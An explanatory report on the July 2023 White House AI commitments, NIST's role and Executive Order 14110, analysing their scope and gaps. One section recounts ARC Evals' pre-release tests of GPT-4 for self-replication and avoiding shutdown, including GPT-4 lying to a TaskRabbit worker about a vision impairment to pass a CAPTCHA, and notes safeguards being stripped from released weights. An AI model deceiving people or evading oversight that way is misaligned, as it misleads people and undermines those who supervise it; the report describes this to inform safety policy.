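# From the July 2023 White House voluntary commitments to the US AI Safety Institute

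## What the US government had in place before July 2023

The US AI Safety Institute was a government office for testing advanced artificial intelligence. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Two steps by President Joe Biden's administration led up to it. On July 21, 2023, seven AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would, among other things, test their strongest models for dangers and guard them against theft. On October 30, Biden signed an executive order that turned parts of those promises into reporting requirements and told NIST to write guidelines for the tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the office continued under a different name.

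### Frontier models, weights and red-teaming

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the capability of the best models of its time. In the spring of 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then trained it further (fine-tuning) to give answers people preferred. The same model could write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a phishing email, so its makers could not infer its dangers from its intended purpose and had to look for them.

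Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. When outside researchers tested GPT-4 before its release, their program exchanged text with the model through an interface, and the weights were on a different server. OpenAI could have cut off that access at any moment, but it could not have recalled a stolen copy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that malicious or reckless outsiders could enhance a stolen model's dangerous capabilities (METR 2024), so theft also weakens any safety test the developer has already run.

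Red-teaming means probing a model for dangerous abilities, flaws and ways to misuse it. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022 and drew on more than 50, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, its safety report on the model. One expert connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and a purchasing tool, and got it to find compounds for sale that were similar to a harmless leukemia drug. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the compound was delivered to the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish why. Someone could repeat the process starting from a dangerous compound. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts, mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, probably favored the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

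### NIST and its risk framework

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It started testing automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s and has since tested face, iris and speaker recognition. Elham Tabassi's October 2023 testimony to Congress on behalf of NIST, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, describes it as a "non-regulatory agency" that depends on partnerships with industry, universities and others. It cannot license a product, fine a company or order one to hand over a model. Tabassi attributes its influence to an open drafting process, which leads people to trust the guidelines and therefore use them.

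In a law of 2020 Congress told NIST to write a guide to managing the risks of AI. The result was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published that January. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for every kind of organization that builds or uses AI, whether an employer that screens job applicants or the developer of a chatbot. NIST sorts the work into four functions:

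- **Govern:** decide who in the organization answers for AI risks and how much risk it will bear.
- **Map:** set down what a system is for, whom it could harm and how.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks over time.
- **Manage:** act on the results, which includes deciding whether to go ahead at all.

NIST's testing advice already resembled what the White House would ask of companies in July. NIST advised organizations to test systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, and to involve independent assessors or at least staff who did not build the system. It also advised that if a system presents unacceptable risk, such as when catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage the risk.

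That rule has little force. The framework is voluntary, and NIST declined to set a level of risk tolerance, so each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. NIST also acknowledged that experts had no agreed and verifiable methods for measuring AI risk. A company applying the framework to a model like GPT-4 would have found no specific test to run and no score at which it should stop.

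In June 2023, NIST launched a public working group on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. By October, about 1,000 volunteers were helping to draft guidelines on topics including checks before release and the disclosure of incidents. Tabassi told Congress that month that the work was still under way.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 less than four months later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

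Congress also began to discuss AI risks differently in 2023. Bills in the previous Congress had mostly dealt with issues such as discrimination, privacy and market power, according to George Washington University's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023). Lawmakers began to call these "near-term risks" and to also discuss "existential risks", such as a general AI that escapes human control.

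Between the two public warnings, on May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent Alphabet. Biden dropped by the meeting, and the officials present included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department contains NIST. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate and verify the systems' safety, and how to secure them against attackers. The July promises covered all of these subjects, but in May the executives committed only to "continue engaging" with the administration.

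Vice President Harris's language afterwards was firmer than the outcome. She said companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, in a statement quoted in WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023). The law firm took the day's events as a sign that the White House was open to further regulation.

The administration's announcements that day were modest. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25, and the Office of Management and Budget would publish draft rules for the government's own use of AI. Only one of the main items directly involved the companies' models. Seven developers, including OpenAI,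 Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to let thousands of people probe their systems that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference. *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists this as public red-teaming. The exercise covered existing systems, so its findings could lead to repairs but could not delay the systems' release. The White House also said it was enlisting government cybersecurity experts to help leading AI companies protect their models and networks.

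### The safety community and the test of GPT-4

By then, a small group outside government had examined GPT-4 for a much stranger danger. The group belonged to the AI safety community, which is made up of researchers, nonprofits and funders concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI. This community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

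Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later joined the US AI Safety Institute, launched the testing project ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he ran. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the project. Christiano advised it, as did Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The team later left ARC and became METR. On its website in 2023, ARC Evals described its work as early-stage and experimental. It also said that where a model brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the choice to build or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it".

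In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes explained why ARC Evals worried about AI systems that act on their own. The harm from most technologies tends to limit itself because a human has to decide when to use them, but this limit doesn't apply to an AI that seeks power and runs without a human in the loop. ARC Evals therefore tested whether a model could replicate autonomously by keeping itself running on a cloud server, obtaining money and computing power, and using them to make more copies of itself. The team assumed the worst case, in which no human tries to stop the model.

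A program described a goal and some tools to the model and prompted it for its next action. The program then carried out the action, returned the result and prompted the model again. The model could run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In the procedure that ARC Evals described, the testers simulated any step that might do real harm. For example, if the model sent an email, a researcher received it and played the recipient. The tasks given to GPT-4 included installing another language model on a new server, planning how to deceive a particular person, and hiring someone online for a small job.

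OpenAI reported that the versions of GPT-4 under test were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model, so its staff helped it by sometimes choosing the best of several proposed actions or correcting kinds of mistakes that they thought fine-tuning would remove. They wanted to estimate the most the model might do for more determined users, and failure with this help is stronger evidence of its limits than failure without it. In one example Barnes gave, the model had the right steps for an online scam but took them in the wrong order, sending out a link to a website it had not yet built.

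It is less clear how far the models were from the threshold, even from the team's own statements. ARC Evals wrote that the most capable public models did not seem able to take fairly basic steps toward replication, but Barnes told the interviewer that models could already do many of the basic components.

In one famous episode, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal this and replied that it had a vision impairment. The short account in the system card gives the impression that the trick worked. According to ARC Evals' fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, a researcher operated the web browser on the model's instructions, the model needed a hint to go back to the worker,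 and the puzzle expired before the model could submit the last answer. The model came up with the lie itself, without any suggestion from the hint.

A larger weakness of the test was that ARC Evals never had the version of GPT-4 that the public got. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to the result, such as in solving problems and handling longer texts. The company wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without either. This was an early case of pre-deployment evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release. OpenAI chose to invite the testers and decided which versions they saw. Barnes wanted laboratories to have to pass a safety evaluation before they even built a much larger model, since use inside a company could be almost as risky as public release,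 but nobody had the authority to require this.

### What was missing

Laurie Harris's 2023 overview for the Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes federal statutes that fund and coordinate AI research or guide federal agencies in their own use of AI. Congress had passed no law to regulate the technology broadly, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found no such law two years later. Members introduced at least 40 bills with AI provisions between January and June 2023, but Congress had enacted none of them by the end of June. AI companies were still subject to general law, and in April 2023 four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, jointly promised to use their existing powers against harms from AI. But no federal body was responsible for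 inspecting frontier models before their release.

The government also had no regular way of learning what the companies were building. Jason Matheny (2023), a former White House official who headed the research organization RAND, proposed reporting requirements in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a House committee on June 22. Companies would report computing clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations, and finished models with more than 100 billion parameters (roughly, the count of a model's weights). Matheny also wanted risk assessments before training, red-teaming before release, and federal contracts that required AI developers to protect large models from theft. One reason Matheny gave was that a serious accident could set back the American AI industry, as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

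In July 2023, a company could train a model larger than GPT-4, find alarming results in its own tests and release the model anyway. No federal rule on AI required it to tell the government. The White House asked companies for voluntary commitments rather than wait for Congress to pass a statute.

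## The July 2023 commitments: what the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, President Biden, joined by company executives at the White House, announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection, a chatbot start-up. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but added that managing the risks of AI would also take new laws, regulations and oversight.

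### How the text came about

Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, ran the administration's AI work from his own office. A month before the announcement, Jeremy Diamond reported in CNN's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that senior officials had been meeting two or three times a week since the spring. In early April, an aide had shown Biden ChatGPT by having it turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden told the advisers in the room, including Zients, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and science adviser Arati Prabhakar, that AI should be a top priority. By June, a senior official expected Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to announce commitments within weeks. Diamond described these commitments as "crafted in coordination with the White House". UPI reported that White House staff were trying to win new commitments from developers, in a story the White House excerpted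 in *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023).

The companies have said less about the talks. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* presents the commitments as the result of a process the White House coordinated. That fits the CNN report, but neither account identifies who drafted which clause or what the companies rejected.

Former President Barack Obama also met AI industry leaders and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination, according to the ABC News report *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). Aides credited him with helping to lay the groundwork for companies to agree to testing before release, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*. Both stories rely on aides to the two presidents.

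Senior executives represented the companies on July 21. A photo caption in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Inflection (Mustafa Suleyman) and Amazon's cloud business (Adam Selipsky), the presidents of OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and Microsoft (Brad Smith), and the heads of global affairs at Meta (Nick Clegg) and Google (Kent Walker).

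The White House published two documents that day. The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has a one-page preamble followed by the eight commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust. A shorter fact sheet paraphrases the commitments and lists 20 governments that the administration had consulted about them. It survives in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Most people read the fact sheet's paraphrase, which is firmer than the full text in several places.

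### Red-teaming

The companies' first commitment was to red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders. For every major public release of a new model within scope, a company would carry out a detailed program of tests and draw on independent experts. It would give "significant attention" to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as whether a model makes it easier to design, obtain or use a weapon;
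- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, with the proviso that these skills also help defenders and might belong in a product;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment;
- the ability of a model to copy itself, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Part of this list is close to what ARC Evals and OpenAI's other outside testers had just tested GPT-4 for. Self-replication had until recently been a worry of the safety community, and now seven large companies had put it on a list of things to check. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research group GovAI, noted that the commitments emphasize national security, whereas NIST's risk framework and similar documents often list it alongside privacy and fairness.

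The companies kept control of the tests, with the power to design the program, choose the experts and decide what counted as enough attention. The text includes no named test or passing score, and it describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", which was fair in 2023. Caleb Withers, a researcher quoted in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, wrote that there was no straightforward way to find the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. Researchers had already repurposed a drug-discovery tool to propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. Withers therefore welcomed the emphasis on outside testers. His colleague Michael Depp added that the listed dangers were mostly existing problems to which AI was being added, so good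 red-teaming would need people from those fields and could build on their work.

The commitment has two further limits. It applies only to public releases, so it did not require companies to test powerful models they used only internally, which had worried Beth Barnes of ARC Evals. It also does not say when testing must happen, although the fact sheet says it will be done before release and the preamble to the full text describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them. Ee and O'Brien asked whether outside experts would get the version about to go on sale or an earlier one that would keep changing. ARC Evals had received only earlier versions of GPT-4.

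The companies also promised to support research on interpretability, which is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on making models harder to misuse. They agreed to describe their red-teaming procedures in public reports.

### Information sharing and the Frontier Model Forum

The second commitment was to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The firm promise was to establish or join "a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards, such as NIST's framework. The forum "can" help members exchange information about new capabilities and threats. Companies would also engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate".

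Read literally, this promise allows a company to join an industry group and never show the government any test results. The fact sheet has stronger wording, which commits the companies to sharing information across the industry and with governments. The 2023 order later made some of this reporting compulsory.

On July 26, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. Ee and O'Brien report that its aims included standardized, independent evaluations of capabilities and safety, and best practices for developing and releasing models. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same commitment to a forum five days earlier but were not among the founders. Amazon and Meta joined later, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of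 all the signatories, lists both among the forum's six members.

Competitors who agree among themselves on how to build or release products risk violating antitrust law, and researchers had worried that this risk would discourage cooperation on safety. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of the commitments might ease that concern.

### Guarding the model weights

The third commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Companies promised to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as core intellectual property. They would limit access to employees whose jobs required it, and would store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". Each company would also run a program to detect insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who might steal or leak the weights.

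The standard for the insider program is whatever protection the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. The promise therefore requires strong protection for models only from companies that already protect their trade secrets well. The text sets no minimum standard and does not describe the attackers a company should be able to keep out.

Ee and O'Brien recount that Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading models. The government had already briefed the leading laboratories on such threats, and the companies themselves had asked for a session on cybersecurity after the May meeting with Vice President Harris. In the CNAS commentary, Bill Drexel doubted that the newer laboratories fully recognized the danger and told them to expect methods that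 had worked even in high-security environments. Just before the announcement, Microsoft was dealing with a hack of US officials' email, organized by the Chinese government, in which the attackers had obtained one of the company's closely guarded keys.

A New York Times report, which ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, pointed out that companies already had an interest in protecting their model weights. Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated that training a frontier system costs tens of millions of dollars. But a company guards its weights according to what it would lose, and if thieves used a stolen model in an attack, most of the damage would fall on other people. Commercial interest alone therefore probably leads to too little security. Fist also noted that fulfilling the promise on paper is very different from fulfilling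 it well enough to reduce the risk.

### The other five commitments

The fourth commitment also concerns security. Companies would use bounties, contests or prizes to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses in their systems, or would add AI to their existing bug bounty programs. Depp thought this worked well for a model on the company's own servers, because one fix protects every user. People who have downloaded a model must each install the fix, and attackers could learn of the flaw from a careless report before users have installed it.

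Under the fifth commitment, companies would develop ways for people to recognize AI-generated sound and images, using either a watermark (a signal hidden in the content) or provenance data (a record of where the content came from). The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Companies would also build tools to check whether a given item came from their own system. The commitment does not cover content that is easy to tell from reality or to recognize as a company's AI, such as the default voice of an assistant. The promise to mark content applies only to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermarking system, and the text sets no deadline for developing one.

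Under the sixth commitment, companies would publish a report for every significant new public model within scope. The report would cover the model's capabilities and limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, effects on fairness and bias, the safety evaluations, and the results of adversarial testing. A company could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card was already roughly this kind of report. The sixth commitment is the easiest to check from outside, because anyone can see whether a report exists and what is missing from it.

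The last two commitments are much vaguer. Companies would "prioritize" research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and "commit generally" to things like empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children. They would also develop frontier AI to help with problems such as climate change, early detection of cancer and cyber threats, and support education about AI, a promise that a large technology company would find hard to break.

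### Which models were in scope

In the full text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

This limit appears in the five commitments with concrete duties: red-teaming, security of weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports. The other three, which cover information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's greatest challenges, don't have the limit, but they also require the least.

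So every model on the market on July 21, 2023 fell outside the concrete promises. That includes all the models in the list and also Llama 2, which Meta had released the same week. The restriction even affected security. GPT-4 was the best general-purpose model in the world and its weights were unreleased, yet on a literal reading OpenAI's specific promises about access, insiders and secure storage did not extend to them. (The commitment's heading has no such limit, so a company could also read it more generously.)

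The White House changed the restriction when more companies joined. On September 12, Zients and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hosted the eight companies named in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's revised text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

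Suppose that Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, had then released a model better than all its earlier ones but weaker than GPT-4. The September wording would have committed Cohere to red-teaming the model and publishing a report on it, while the July wording would have committed it to neither. The table applies the two versions to other cases, most of them hypothetical.

| Model | July wording | September wording |
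|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 or Llama 2, already released | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A new OpenAI model stronger than GPT-4 | In scope | In scope |
| A new, cheaper OpenAI model weaker than GPT-4 | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A new Meta model stronger than Llama 2 but weaker than GPT-4 | Out of scope | In scope |
| A model stronger than every rival's, from a company with an even stronger unreleased one | In scope | Out of scope |

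The last row reflects an oddity in the drafting. The July text compares a new model with models already released, whereas the September text compares it with the best model the company has "produced". A company holding back its strongest model could therefore release its second strongest without the September commitments covering it. For most companies, though, the September version is broader. Few of the eight newcomers were likely to overtake GPT-4 soon, so the July version would have required almost nothing of them.

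Neither version includes a measure of "more powerful". A model that outdid GPT-4 at designing proteins but could do nothing else would presumably not be more powerful "overall". Fist thought that narrow systems would also need regulation, but that voluntary promises could hardly reach the makers of these systems because there are so many more such makers. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to the summer of 2023 or changes as new models are released. If it changes, a model that only matched a rival's newest one would be out of scope under the July wording.

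The September text contains other concessions. Companies would attend to the five red-teaming subjects "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Their red-teaming and information sharing would have to be consistent with privacy law and their contracts. A new sentence recognizes that companies have different responsibilities, which makes sense for a group that included a chipmaker and a seller of office software. But Wang and colleagues later criticized the use of one list for such different businesses, since some of them largely do not develop models and have few weights to protect.

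Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, after it launched its Apple Intelligence product.

### How long the promises last

The commitments have no end date, but the companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The preamble describes the promises as a first step toward binding obligations and says the administration would continue to take executive action and pursue legislation. In September the White House called them a "bridge to government action".

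The clause does not define when two sets of rules cover substantially the same issues, or require the regulation to be American. European regulators were about to adopt AI laws at the time, so a company could argue that those would count. The clause also has no provision for letting only part of the list lapse, though a regulation might cover public reports and leave out the security of weights.

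The companies made the commitments to the White House under Biden, but how long they last depends on regulation, not on who is president. Wang and colleagues note that revoking Biden's executive order did not undo them. The companies only "intend" the commitments to last, however, so one that changed its mind would be abandoning a stated intention. The text contains no procedure for withdrawing and no duty to announce a withdrawal.

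### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism in July was about enforcement. Jeremy Kahn wrote in Fortune that the administration could do little more than publicly shame a company that drifted from its promises (*There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, 2023). Asked about enforcement, Zients told NPR that the White House would use "every lever that we have in the federal government", though he did not name one in the interview, and that legislation was also necessary (*The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, Michigan Public, 2023).

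Lawyers identified one possible legal consequence for a company that broke its commitments. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission's founding statute lets it act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has treated broken public promises as deceptive before. The law firm briefing *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, from Davis Wright Tremaine, concluded that a company that failed to keep its commitments could face such a case. This would probably work only for the clearest breaches. It would be much easier to prove that a company had not published a report than that it had given too little "attention" to chemical weapons.

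Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, either. Fist applauded the commitments but wanted them paired with ways for companies to prove that they had met them. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House set up no such mechanism, so they had to score the companies using only what the companies had published. The average score was 53 percent. The commitments also had no deadlines. Biden said the companies would act immediately, but that gave no date for finishing a watermarking system that did not yet exist.

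Perhaps the most serious gap is that the commitments do not tie a model's release to its test results. A company could find that its new model gave useful help with a biological weapon, document this and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments. Ee and O'Brien observed that the text had no process for using red-team results in release decisions, not even a requirement that senior managers see them. NIST's framework, which was also voluntary, had advised companies to stop when a risk was unacceptable. A company might be reluctant to ignore bad results, especially if it had to publish them, but the text allows companies to withhold sensitive findings about dangerous capabilities, which would matter most.

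#### Open weights

Meta had publicly released the weights of Llama 2, and the critics immediately saw that this conflicted with a promise to guard weights. The full text avoids the conflict by covering only unreleased weights. The fact sheet adds that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called this line "a gaping hole". People who have a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards, and an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model had appeared online within a day. Fist explained that further training can restore behavior the developer had suppressed, so many of the other promises lose much of their value if a company publishes the weights.

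When Kahn asked Meta about this, a spokesperson replied that open release spreads the benefits of AI widely and lets a community find and fix vulnerabilities. The spokesperson added that Meta had tested Llama 2 with its own experts and with selected outside partners. Kahn expected the company to argue in future that it had "considered" the risks, which is all the fact sheet requires.

Meta's argument is somewhat persuasive for a model like Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4. But Scharre's objection still applies, because people who find a flaw in a released model cannot recall the copies. The companies disagreed about open release, and most of the other six were more reluctant than Meta, so a list that all seven could sign was unlikely to include a rule on it.

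#### Watermarks for text

The full version of the watermarking commitment covers only audio and visual material, not text. The omission was easy to miss, since the fact sheet refers to AI-generated "content" and Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that the pledge included text. Withers called it a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the day mainly produced text, and Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitment left out written disinformation campaigns. The technical excuse was that text watermarks are hard to make robust, and Withers acknowledged that paraphrasing can defeat them. But people can also edit images to remove a watermark, and the companies had agreed to work on those.

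#### Existing practice and the role of the large companies

The New York Times report called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and said they mostly reflected what the companies were already doing. Kahn agreed about the public reports and some of the testing. Anna Makanju of OpenAI saw the commitments as adding specific practices to the debate as governments considered new laws. The two views are compatible, because a written promise to continue a good practice gives the public little new at signing but has some value when racing competitors might be tempted to drop the practice.

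Others objected to who had taken part in the discussions. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that corporate leaders should take part in the conversation but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, warned that established firms could shape the rules to their own advantage while newcomers had no say. The White House pointed to its meetings with civil rights and union leaders and said that other companies were welcome to join. Cohere and Stability AI, among others, later did, but only after the first seven had agreed on the commitments. Fist noted, however, that the original seven included most of the companies able to build a frontier model.

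The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) offered the main defense of the approach, which was that governments and companies can write and revise voluntary commitments much faster than legislators can pass laws, and the technology was moving fast. The revision in September, less than eight weeks later, supports this. But speed does not help with enforcement, as the administration acknowledged. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Zients said that the government needed legislation to hire experts and to gain "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable".

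Reporters disagreed about whether the promises would make that legislation less likely. Axios wrote that opponents could use them as a reason to go slowly on the tougher bills then before Congress. The Times wrote that the companies hoped to forestall or shape regulation, but that the agreement was too weak to slow lawmakers down. Congress did not pass a broad AI law, but it had been far from agreement before July too, so this is poor evidence that the commitments were the cause. The administration could act without Congress through an executive order, which it was already drafting.

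## The October 2023 order: how promises became tasks and reporting duties

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, a little over three months after the first seven companies made their commitments. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Many of those pages cover subjects such as visas, federal hiring and work with allies. Most of the provisions that correspond to the 2023 commitments are in section 4, on safety and security.

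That week, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England that the order "builds on these commitments". She said it directs her department to "ask" developers about the red-teaming, safety and cybersecurity measures for their next models, although the order itself uses "require". She called "voluntary measures coupled with reporting requirements" an important step toward safe development (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*).

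The American companies' voluntary commitments stayed in force alongside the order. Section 11 instructs the secretary of state to encourage allies to support similar voluntary commitments.

### The tasks for NIST

Section 4.1 gave the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to complete a list of tasks. That put the deadline at July 26, 2024. NIST had to:

- write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI;
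- write a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework, a guide to building software with fewer security flaws. The new part would cover generative AI and dual-use foundation models, the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose serious risks;
- launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, with a focus on harmful abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
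- establish guidelines that would enable developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, to red-team their systems, along with guidelines for assessing and managing the safety and security of such models;
- help to make testbeds available, which are facilities equipped for rigorous and repeatable tests. NIST would do this with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

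NIST had to finish the two companions within the 270 days, but for the benchmarks it only had to launch an initiative. This lighter requirement was realistic because there was little agreement on how to measure AI risk. The red-teaming guidelines excluded AI that forms part of a national security system, such as a weapon or an intelligence tool.

The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, had the same 270 days to plan its own evaluation tools. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of current systems, so that they would not be outdated as soon as a stronger model appeared.

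In July the companies had promised to red-team their models, but there was no agreed definition of a good test. Section 4.1 of the order gave NIST, a federal agency, the job of writing guidelines that would provide one. These guidelines would only be advice, and could gain some force only through the next section, which covers what companies must report.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models".

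The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (it learns from the raw data, for instance by predicting the next word, without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It also performs at a high level, or could easily do so after modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The definition gives three examples of such a risk:

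- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The last example is close to what ARC Evals had looked for in GPT-4. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. Someone who stole the model could remove those safeguards.

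Developers of such models had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training, including how they protected it against "sophisticated threats". They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, what physical and digital security protected the weights, their red-team results, and what they had done to meet safety objectives. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

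The red-teaming requirement depended on section 4.1, because companies had to disclose how a model performed in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". Specific guidance would let officials compare results across companies, but if it was vague or late, each company would report on whatever tests it had chosen, in its own terms.

The reports were due to begin 180 days before the deadline for NIST's guidance, so the order contains a stopgap. Until the guidance existed, companies would report the results of any model tests they had conducted relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These are four of the five subjects from the companies' first commitment, in much the same words. The order leaves out the fifth, bias and other societal risks, and also omits chemical and radiological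 weapons.

The stopgap covers only tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run none would have had no results to report. The wording that would apply once NIST had published its guidance presupposes that companies test their models, but section 4.2 does not require them to. It also gives no official the power to delay a release. A company with alarming results could still release the model, as it could under the 2023 commitments, but it would have to tell the government, which could respond with whatever other powers it had.

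The order's reporting requirement went well beyond the red-teaming commitment, which covered only public releases. It applied from the time a company began planning a training run, so it also covered powerful models that the company kept for its own use.

### The Defense Production Act

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that a president needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to order private companies to hand over information. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to make disclosures about future large models.

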